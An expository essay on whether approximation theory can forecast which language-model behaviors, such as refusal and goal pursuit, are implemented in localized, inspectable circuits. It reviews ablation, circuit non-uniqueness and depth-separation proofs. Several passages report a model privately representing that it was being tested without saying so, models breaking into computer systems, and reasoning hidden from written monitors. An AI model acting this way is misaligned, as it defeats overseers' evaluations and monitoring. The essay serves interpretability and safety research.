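# Can approximation theory predict which behaviors models will implement modularly?

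## The question and the ideas it uses

Approximation theory is the mathematics of how large a neural network must be to approximate a target function to within a given error. One of its main results is that networks with many layers need far fewer adjustable numbers than networks with a single layer to represent functions built from simple parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the computation inside a trained network produces its behavior. One idea connecting the two fields is that if a behavior consists of simple parts, the trained network may contain matching parts that people could find.

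The question is of practical interest for safety. A developer may want to know whether a language model will reliably refuse dangerous requests, or whether it is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Tests of the model's outputs cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists matters that such tests cannot settle, including intentions that never show in the output and the absence of a capability, since a test can only confirm that a capability is present. Looking inside the model can help, but it takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and the relevant computation may be scattered across the model. It would therefore be useful to predict, from the nature of the behavior alone, whether a model's refusals or its pursuit of a goal will be located in a part that people can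 find and check.

### What a network computes

A neural network consists of small computing units, also called neurons. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of a network is the number of its layers.

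Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is "exclusive or" (XOR): given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the early kind, the perceptron, cannot do this. Such a unit in effect draws one straight line through the space of inputs, and no straight line has the two "yes" cases on one side and the two "no" cases on the other. Two layers are enough. The hidden layer, between input and output, has two units:

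h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ counts how many inputs are on. The unit h₂ is active only when both are on, so it computes "and". The output is the count, minus two when both inputs are on. The network has nine parameters (six weights and three biases) and is easy to understand because each hidden unit does one job that has a name.

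A person chose those nine numbers, but a real network learns them in training, through a procedure called gradient descent. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Gradient descent doesn't require any unit to compute "and" or any other function with a name, and real networks have far too many parameters to inspect by hand. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

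### What a transformer adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

A layer has two components. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes them, each head reads from the streams at the current and earlier positions, weights those positions by relevance, gathers information from them and writes the result to the current stream. The other component is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network much like the XOR example but thousands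 of units wide, which works on each position separately. Both components add their output to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is therefore a plain sum:

stream = embedding + (attention + MLP of layer 1) + … + (attention + MLP of layer ℓ)

This lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from separate components and study each one. It also means that every component writes to the same space. The architecture does not reserve any region of the stream for grammar, arithmetic or deciding whether to refuse.

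After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an illustration in which the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. A long answer therefore takes many passes through the same layers, and each pass can use the text that earlier passes produced.

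### Refusal and goal pursuit

Refusal and goal pursuit are behaviors, meaning patterns in how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. One can define them without examining the model's internals.

A model refuses when it declines a request it could otherwise carry out. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the model replies that embezzling is a felony and that it cannot help. Developers can train a model to refuse by pairing the request with two replies, the refusal and one that starts with advice on fake expense reports, and adjusting the weights to make the refusal more likely. To be useful, refusal must also be selective, which requires the model to distinguish requests about embezzlement from requests about bookkeeping.

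Goal pursuit is harder to define. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an account from psychology, in which goal-directed behavior means choosing actions according to their outcomes. The hallmarks of such behavior include keeping to the goal over time and ignoring distractions. Suppose a model with access to a computer is asked to make a program pass its tests. It edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message, tries a different repair, and ignores an unrelated warning in the log. Its actions change with the circumstances but keep leading toward the same result.

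This description of goal pursuit leaves open whether anything inside the model should be called a "goal". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioral from mechanistic ways of attributing goals and finds problems with both. Goal pursuit is visible only over a series of steps, whereas a refusal can be visible in a single reply, often in its first few words. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it arrived at one particular token, and that behaviors that span many tokens remain hard to summarize.

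### Features, directions, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French. Researchers use the term loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that are called features, from individual neurons to the nodes of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis.

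In the XOR network, the feature "both inputs are on" has its own neuron, h₂, but a feature can also be spread across several neurons. Suppose the layer instead held the sum u = h₁ + h₂ and the difference v = h₁ − h₂. Both equal 1 when only one input is on, so neither is the "and" signal, but (u − v)/2 recovers it exactly. The feature is now a direction, which is a fixed vector in the layer's activation space, where each neuron has one axis. The strength of the feature is how far an activation extends along that direction. Directions matter especially in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the individual axes and there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with one.

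Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component or a direction to test whether a behavior depends on it. Setting h₂ to zero in the XOR network leaves the output correct for three of the four inputs, but the output becomes 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. In the mixed version, replacing u and v by their average has the same effect, although it removes no single neuron. Researchers often pair ablation with steering, in which they add some amount of a direction to the activations and check whether the behavior appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests the feature is necessary for the behavior on the inputs tried, while steering suggests it is sufficient to produce the behavior in that context.

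A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given task. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that still reproduces a behavior across a set of test questions. Others trace how features combine to produce the answer to one question. Either way, the circuit they find may be real but incomplete, because the model may have other pathways to the same output.

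### The five-step forecast

With these terms in place, the argument from approximation theory to interpretability has five steps:

1. The behavior is a composition of simple parts.
2. Deep sparse networks, in which each unit takes input from only a few others, represent such compositions cheaply.
3. Training finds a cheap network.
4. The cheap network keeps the parts separate.
5. People or their tools can find separate parts and read them.

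If all five hold, the mechanism behind the behavior will be localized and readable. For refusal, the parts might be recognizing the topic, judging whether the request is for help with something harmful, and choosing between an answer and an apology. For goal pursuit, they might be retaining the goal, predicting the result of each available action, and comparing the predictions.

The forecast needs every link in the chain to hold. If each link held with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold with a probability of only about 0.59. A broken link removes a reason to expect a readable part, but there could still be one, because a mechanism could be compact for an unrelated reason, such as how developers trained the behavior.

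A behavior might not be a composition of simple parts. A refusal policy, for example, might cover ten thousand forbidden topics with nothing in common. There would then be no short list of parts to look for, and the later steps would not apply. The premise could also be too broad to be useful. "Composition of simple parts" has an exact counterpart, compositional sparsity, which Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put at the center of their account of why deep learning works. If nearly every behavior has this property, including refusal and goal pursuit, it cannot distinguish readable mechanisms from scattered ones.

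Approximation theory's contribution is the claim that deep sparse networks need few parameters. If this claim were false for the functions that language models compute, a network that followed the structure of the task would need as many parameters as one that ignored it. The number of parameters would then be no reason to expect the first network rather than the second.

A proof that a small network exists does not show that training will find it, and if training finds a different network, the forecast does not describe the trained model. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) separates whether a network of a given width and depth can represent the target compositionally from whether gradient-based training finds such a network with non-negligible probability, and notes that classical approximation theory deals only with existence. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees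 with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also warns that efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning.

Training might also find a small network made of unexpected parts. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question which decomposition a network will learn when a function has several. XOR is one such function. One network computes it with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. This network has the same size and outputs as the textbook's, but its units detect "only the first input is on" and "only the second is on", so it has no "and" unit.

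Suppose next that the network is small but does not keep its parts separate. *Break It Down* (2023) describes two ways a model might solve a task made of subroutines. It might have a subnetwork for each subroutine and combine their results, or it might have learned only the conjunction, perhaps as a set of templates, with no part that corresponds to either subroutine alone. If the model has learned only the conjunction, or if the parts exist but share most of their weights, altering how it classifies things as harmful would also disturb whatever else uses the same weights.

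However, a computation spread across many neurons can still be separate from others. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) observes that a rotation of the activation space can distribute two independent computations over every neuron and still leave each in its own subspace, much as u and v both carried the "and" signal above. The premise requires that one can change a part without disturbing the others, but the parts may share neurons.

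A network's parts could be separate without being understandable to people. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, directly addresses how the two properties are linked. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues note that the boundaries between layers need not match intelligible units of computation, since a network can compress a many-layered calculation into fewer layers or stretch it over more. A layer-by-layer search could therefore cut through the parts it is meant to find. They also rely on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, roughly that people can understand compact mechanisms. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no word. If the conjecture fails in this way, researchers could identify the part responsible for refusals, and even switch it off, without being able to predict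 which new requests would activate it.

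## What it means for a behavior to be localized, modular or inspectable

The five-step forecast ends by predicting a localized, readable mechanism. Researchers support such claims by finding a small set of components, a single direction, a part they can remove without damage elsewhere, or a description that a person understands. Any of these can exist without the others, so each needs its own test.

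| Property | What has to be true | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Few components | A small share of the units or connections carries the behavior | Neutralize everything else and see whether the behavior survives |
| One direction | Moving activations along one vector turns the behavior on or off | Steer along the vector, or ablate it |
| Separable parts | Removing one part harms one function and spares the rest | Ablate the part and test several functions |
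| Readability | A description of the mechanism predicts what the model will do | Predict the outputs on new inputs and compare |

One direction can control a behavior that many components compute. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would cause harm with the answer.

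The cause lay in attention. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and copies a "value" from those that match best. In Haiku, features that detect harm acted on the keys and a refusal feature acted on the queries. Together they reduced the heads' attention to the correct answer. Subtracting the single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. By the steering test this behavior is highly localized, but the test doesn't reveal the rest of the mechanism, which includes the harm features, the heads that combine them with the refusal feature, and whatever represents the correct answer.

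In the opposite case, a tool can partly read a mechanism that nobody has located. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the vector the text must contain. The method works on the whole vector, however many components contributed to it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

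The training doesn't reward the text for being true or understandable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by independent methods. The text also describes only what the model represents at one moment, not the steps that led there or the output that a different prompt would produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool with the same limitation. It uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

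### Measuring size, dependence and overlap

Researchers measure how many components a behavior needs by representing the model as a computation graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two components if one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this graph has about 32,500 edges. A circuit's size is its number of edges, or their share of the total.

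A circuit is sufficient for a task if the model still performs the task when researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit. It is necessary if the model fails when they replace the circuit's activations and leave the rest intact. Both results depend on the replacement values. Activations from a slightly altered prompt still carry much of the original information, so a circuit can pass the sufficiency test with those values and fail it with zeros.

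A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

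Testing whether a behavior needs certain parts of a network requires a control, because removing any parts can do general damage. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) ablated five attention heads in OLMo 1B that seemed responsible for continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Accuracy fell by 81 points, but ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the drop was not specific to the suspected heads.

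The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = (edges in both) / (edges in at least one)

The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It can mislead when one circuit is much larger than the other. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, their IoU is only 0.25. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore also divided the intersection by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 in this example.

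Graph modularity is a measure of separation that needs no task at all. An algorithm sorts the units into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between, and a common score is

Q = (share of connection weight inside groups) − (share expected if the same units were connected at random)

Earlier studies had found clusters of this kind in ordinary networks. Csordás and colleagues objected that a cluster need not correspond to a function. Two computations can pass through the same units but use different weights, in which case the units do little more than carry signals. Q measures a network's layout, but showing whether that layout matters for a behavior requires ablation.

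### Early experiments on separate parts

Csordás and colleagues looked for functional parts directly. They froze a trained network's weights, attached an on–off switch to each one, and trained the switches to keep the network performing one subtask with as few weights as possible. The weights that stayed on were the module for that subtask. They then tested whether networks use different modules for different functions, and whether networks reuse a module when its function is needed again.

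To study different functions, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations. The networks used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers. When only its addition weights were kept, a simple feedforward network still added even if the input called for multiplication. An LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps, tended to produce invalid outputs instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

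To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues had networks compute a + b and c + d through separate inputs and outputs. One adder could have served for both, but the networks learned two. Removing the weights for the first sum lowered the feedforward network's accuracy on that sum to 20% and left it at 94% on the other. The adders were separable but redundant, so repairing one would not have fixed the other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard to learn because the same weights would have to both route the numbers and transform them. If a language model had learned two separate recognizers for harmful requests, an inspector who found one would have found only half of the mechanism.

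*Break It Down* applied a similar method to tasks made of two subroutines. In one task, a network had to pick the odd one out of four images. The other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. The paper searched for a subnetwork that computed "inside" but not "touching". Ablating this subnetwork should harm judgments about "inside" and leave those about "touching" mostly intact.

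Many of the image and language models showed this pattern, and in some tasks both subroutines were modular. Results on other tasks were mixed. In an image model trained on a rule about number and contact, a small separate subnetwork handled contact, while the handling of number was more diffuse. One behavior can therefore be partly modular. Three of the results were not significantly different from those of the same search in randomly initialized networks, so they are not evidence of learned structure. The method also requires researchers to name the subroutines in advance, which is easy for "inside" and "touching" but much harder for refusal.

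*Break It Down* suggests Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio's approximation theory as a possible starting point for explaining when such structure arises. That proposal is close to the five-step forecast, and the experiments give it some support on tasks whose parts the experimenters chose.

### Two circuits for one task

In one of the image models in *Break It Down*, repeated searches for the same subroutine found heavily overlapping subnetworks, as one would expect if there were a single mechanism to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption of a single mechanism by forcing the search to avoid what it had already found.

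Their main example is indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in circuit research. Given "After Laura and Kevin went to the office, Kevin gave a ring to", the model should continue with "Laura". An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Each edge e in GPT-2 small gets an adjustable score l_e, which the function σ turns into a probability of keeping the edge. Training adjusts the scores to minimize

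L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

Here L_fidelity is low when the selected edges perform the task with all other edges set to zero, L_sparsity is low when there are few of them, and L_complete is low when the rest of the model fails without them. The λs set the weight of each term. The new term is the last one. If R is the circuit from an earlier search and |E| the total number of edges,

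L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

so every edge that the new circuit shares with the old one adds to the loss. Chen and colleagues call the results "sheaves" rather than circuits, because they have to work with everything else at zero. The search found this pair:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
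| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either one, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the overlap term, two searches from different random starting points gave an IoU of 18.5%, which a researcher might have interpreted as a stable core with some noise around it. The circuits' nodes overlap more than their edges, with an IoU of 64.2%, but this is not far above chance because each circuit includes about 70% of all nodes.

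Without A, the model performs no better than guessing, so A and B should not be pictured as independent copies of a mechanism. If they were, B would still perform the task after A was removed. Either the 96 edges they share are important to both, or removing a thousand edges does the kind of general damage seen in Xu's controls. Chen and colleagues showed that two very different subgraphs are each sufficient, but not how much each contributes in the intact model.

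The result also held on eight other benchmarks of grammar and code, where pairs of circuits had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0% and accuracies above 91%. In twenty successive searches on IOI, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. Other search methods were also unstable. One returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it examined the heads, and another did so when they changed the names in the prompts.

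This freedom exists partly because the test is lenient. The lowest IoU between IOI circuits found with Edge Pruning was 6.4% when a circuit only had to favor the right name, and 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities for all possible next words. A stricter definition of the behavior leaves fewer ways to perform it, although the stricter circuits may also contain edges unrelated to the task.

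### Three edges

A weaker form of the single-mechanism view would still be true if all the circuits depended on a common core. The 11 edges that appeared in all twenty IOI circuits score over 90% on their own. Within those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that scores 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head near the end of the network, then to the output.

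In the full model, removing any one of the three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from their circuit search, they found no circuit that did well on IOI as a whole. But when they split the prompts into two sets by the order of the names, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each set that did not use the three edges. They conclude that no component is indispensable, and that these edges seemed essential only because they had treated IOI as a single task.

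The three edges must also affect the output by routes other than the chain, because the ablation figures don't fit a chain alone. Cutting any one edge already stops the signal along the chain, so a second cut should do no further harm if the chain was the only route.

The chain also may not identify indirect objects in any ordinary sense. Its middle edge feeds only the head's value input. Because nothing reaches the queries and keys, the head's attention cannot depend on the words, and its output can only pool all of them. Pooling preserves one clue, which is that the wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once. A circuit could use this clue to do well on the benchmark and still lack most of what the full model does with such sentences. If a benchmark allows a shortcut, finding a small circuit that is sufficient for the task is weak evidence of having found a mechanism.

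### Why there might be many circuits

Chen and colleagues explain their results by counting. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, each edge contributes a roughly fixed amount to the model's final scores, and the effect of a circuit is roughly the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose a circuit has s edges out of E available ones. Suppose also that researchers record D numbers, such as the scores for the candidate answers on every test prompt, that no edge changes any of these by more than B, and that differences below δ are negligible. The possible effects then fit into at most

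K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes, where the brackets mean rounding up. If there are more possible circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box and so have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per box, two of them must also have few edges in common. A small difference in scores does not change the answer as long as it stays below half of the right answer's lead.

This proof supports less than the experiments do. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but both could differ from the full model. Chen and colleagues assume separately that they match it. In the proof, E is the number of heads and MLPs, which is 156 for GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than 2^156 possible circuits. Since K is at least 2^D, the count guarantees a match only on fewer than 156 recorded numbers, and a test set of a thousand prompts produces many more. Real networks may well contain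 more duplication than this worst case, for example because of superposition, but that would have to be measured in each network.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that searches return different circuits but dispute that the differences matter. In their copying task, the model should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and obtained 75 circuits.

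Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one subgraph from a large set of equivalent ones, all of which carry out the same computation. The circuits it found looked specialized, since they differed between bands and were larger for rare tokens, but edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the others. In all models except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped internal activations between bands, the representations were interchangeable.

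Finding no difference could also mean that the tests were too weak to detect one. To check this, small transformers were trained to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss small effects in the copying task, and they did not cover specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

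These results fit those of Chen and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the inputs, whereas Chen and colleagues rewarded their search for finding different circuits. Even with that reward, all twenty IOI circuits shared 11 edges, which could perform most of the task on their own. Both results are compatible with many sets of connections carrying out the same coarse-level computation. On IOI, however, nobody has shown that circuits A and B compute the answer in the same way, and the three-edge chain suggests that some sufficient circuits use a cruder method.

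Approximation theory starts from the function, so its prediction is the same for any two networks that compute that function, even if they use different mechanisms. Xu compared three models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which solve IOI in the sense that they rank the right name above the wrong one. Ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia 1B. The same kind of ablation raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo 1B, which relied most on heads that suppress the repeated name. OLMoE relied most on heads that attend to the right name, but ablating heads of that type in Pythia slightly improved its performance. A forecast from the task alone could not have picked the right type of head for all three models.

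The theory could at most predict a property that all the sufficient circuits share, such as their approximate size or the intermediate results they compute. Predicting only that some small circuit exists would be too easy, since Chen and colleagues found one with a few percent of the edges for every benchmark they tried. To be informative, the theory would have to predict that one behavior will need a larger circuit than another, or that its circuits will overlap more, with the units and the standard of success fixed beforehand.

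How much non-uniqueness matters also depends on the purpose. Developers can detect that a model is about to refuse from one reliable internal signal, even if there are others. But to show that a model can no longer pursue some goal, they would have to rule out every circuit sufficient for pursuing it.

### Do networks reduce to readable parts?

Many researchers doubt that searching for parts is the right way to understand networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare language models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. They also doubt that an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, can capture what an advanced model does when its weights take up terabytes. If it could, a much smaller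 model should have been able to do the same things. Shortening the explanation means leaving out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features, performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use those to monitor and change a model's behavior.

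The compression argument is strong against explaining a whole model but weaker against forecasting which behaviors will be modular, because the forecast concerns one behavior at a time. A model can need terabytes for everything it knows and still have a compact mechanism for copying a token. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer for refusal, because a short description that covers ordinary harmful requests could fail on the disguised ones that developers worry about.

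*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defends the search for parts on principle, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the goal as reading a network like a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context. One obstacle they describe is that features share a limited space, so large weights can connect features that never interact in practice, and someone reading the network would mistake these connections for part of the program. If researchers could identify such weights, they might delete them, leaving a sparser network that shows its real circuits. Turner and colleagues are testing this on a one-layer transformer. Chen and colleagues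 also still regard circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to treating one of them as the unique explanation.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's long-term aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behavior. It now prioritizes work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction.

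Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigations of misconduct, such as models breaking into real computer systems, also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers have found it difficult to explain the mechanisms fully, but they can translate internal activity into text well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

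A diffuse mechanism may therefore still be inspectable. The five-step forecast infers readability from separate parts, but a tool that translates whole activation vectors can work without identifying those parts. However, such a tool doesn't provide what a separate part would, which is a component to remove and a reason to expect the same behavior on untested inputs.

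## What the theorems on depth and composition prove

Approximation theory supports the first two steps of the forecast, that a behavior is a composition of simple parts and that deep sparse networks represent such compositions efficiently. Mathematicians have proved versions of both claims, but their proofs concern whole classes of functions and networks that could exist. Applying them to one behavior of one trained model takes further argument.

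### The curse of dimensionality

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if the layer is wide enough. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, prove a simple case that shows how many units are enough. The function takes one input between 0 and 1, and its output never changes more than C times as fast as its input. If ε is the largest acceptable error, the proof divides the interval into C/ε equal pieces and assigns one unit to each. Each unit switches on where its piece begins and adds the amount by which the function has changed since the previous piece began. The resulting staircase stays within ε of the function everywhere.

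With more than one input, the pieces become boxes. If each input needs 10 intervals, two inputs need 100 boxes and eight inputs need 100 million. This exponential growth in the number of boxes as inputs are added is called the curse of dimensionality.

Smooth functions cost less, because knowing such a function at one point reveals more about its values nearby. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, considered functions of d inputs with r bounded derivatives, and required the error to be at most ε on every input. A shallow network, meaning one with a single hidden layer, then needs on the order of

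N_shallow = ε^(−d/r)

units. No smaller number is enough for every function in the class. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, point out that this limit applies to all reasonable methods of approximation, including deep networks. Adding layers therefore doesn't lift the curse by itself. The function must also have some structure that the layers can use.

### Functions with a tree structure

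Suppose that a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs:

f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

Multiplying eight numbers two at a time has this form. There are seven constituent functions with two inputs each, and their computation graph is a binary tree. In general, a binary tree with d inputs has d − 1 constituent functions. Poggio and colleagues proved that a deep network with the same graph needs on the order of

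N_deep = (d − 1) ε^(−2/r)

units. Each constituent function has only two inputs, so by the shallow rate a small one-layer network with about ε^(−2/r) units can approximate it, and the deep network contains d − 1 of these. It remains to show that their errors do not get out of hand. The proof assumes that the output of each constituent function can change at most a fixed number of times as fast as its inputs. A small error in the inputs of h₅ then causes only a limited error in its output, to which the network standing in for h₅ adds a small error of its own.

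With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, the two formulas give these numbers of units:

| Inputs | Shallow network, any smooth function | Deep network, tree function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 million | 700 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 99,900 |

With two inputs there is nothing to decompose, so the two figures are equal. The figures for eight inputs fall to 10,000 and 70 when r = 2, so the gap is narrower for smoother functions.

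The constants can be large when the graph is deep. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) considers a chain of L functions, each of which multiplies errors by at most K. If a network approximates each function to within ε, its final error is at most L·K^(L−1)·ε. With K = 2, this bound is 12ε for a chain of three functions and 5,120ε for a chain of ten. To keep the final error of the longer chain at 0.1, the error in each part might have to be thousands of times smaller than 0.1, which takes more units.

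The deep rate also assumes that the network's graph contains the function's graph. A large enough fully connected network contains it, along with many others, and could compute f by setting the unneeded weights to zero. Poggio and Fraser call it an open question whether training on data can match a network to one of the function's sparse graphs.

The savings come from giving each part few inputs. They do not require the network to reuse the same weights wherever it does the same job, as convolutional networks for images do. The formula adds up the sizes of all the parts, including duplicates. It is therefore compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks learned two separate adders where one would have been enough.

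### Depth separation

Some smooth functions of eight inputs require the 100 million units in the table, but perhaps only functions without a tree structure do. Poggio and colleagues consider it natural to assume that shallow networks need just as many units for tree functions, but the rate itself does not prove this. Proving that depth matters requires a function that a small deep network can compute but no small shallow network can approximate. A theorem that proves such a function exists is called a depth separation.

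One of them starts from the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

Applying t to its own output gives a function with two teeth, and each further application doubles the number of teeth. Ten layers of two units therefore produce 512 teeth, with 1,024 straight segments. A network with one hidden layer can only add its units' outputs, and each unit contributes at most one bend, so it needs 1,023 units to compute the function that the deep network computes with 20.

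Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended this idea to approximation. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64. The proof counts how often a function crosses the level ½:

1. A function with few crossings is a poor approximation to one with many. If it crosses a tenth as often, it is on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least 40% of the intervals between the other function's crossings.
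2. A network with few layers has few crossings. With m units in l layers, a ReLU network has at most 2(2m/l)^l of them, so the number of layers appears in the exponent and the number of units only in the base.
3. A network with many layers can have very many crossings, as the tents show.

The theorem shows an advantage for depth only for large networks. For k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem rules out shallower ones only up to 1,024 units. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, and a network with 20 layers would need more than a million units to approximate the same function.

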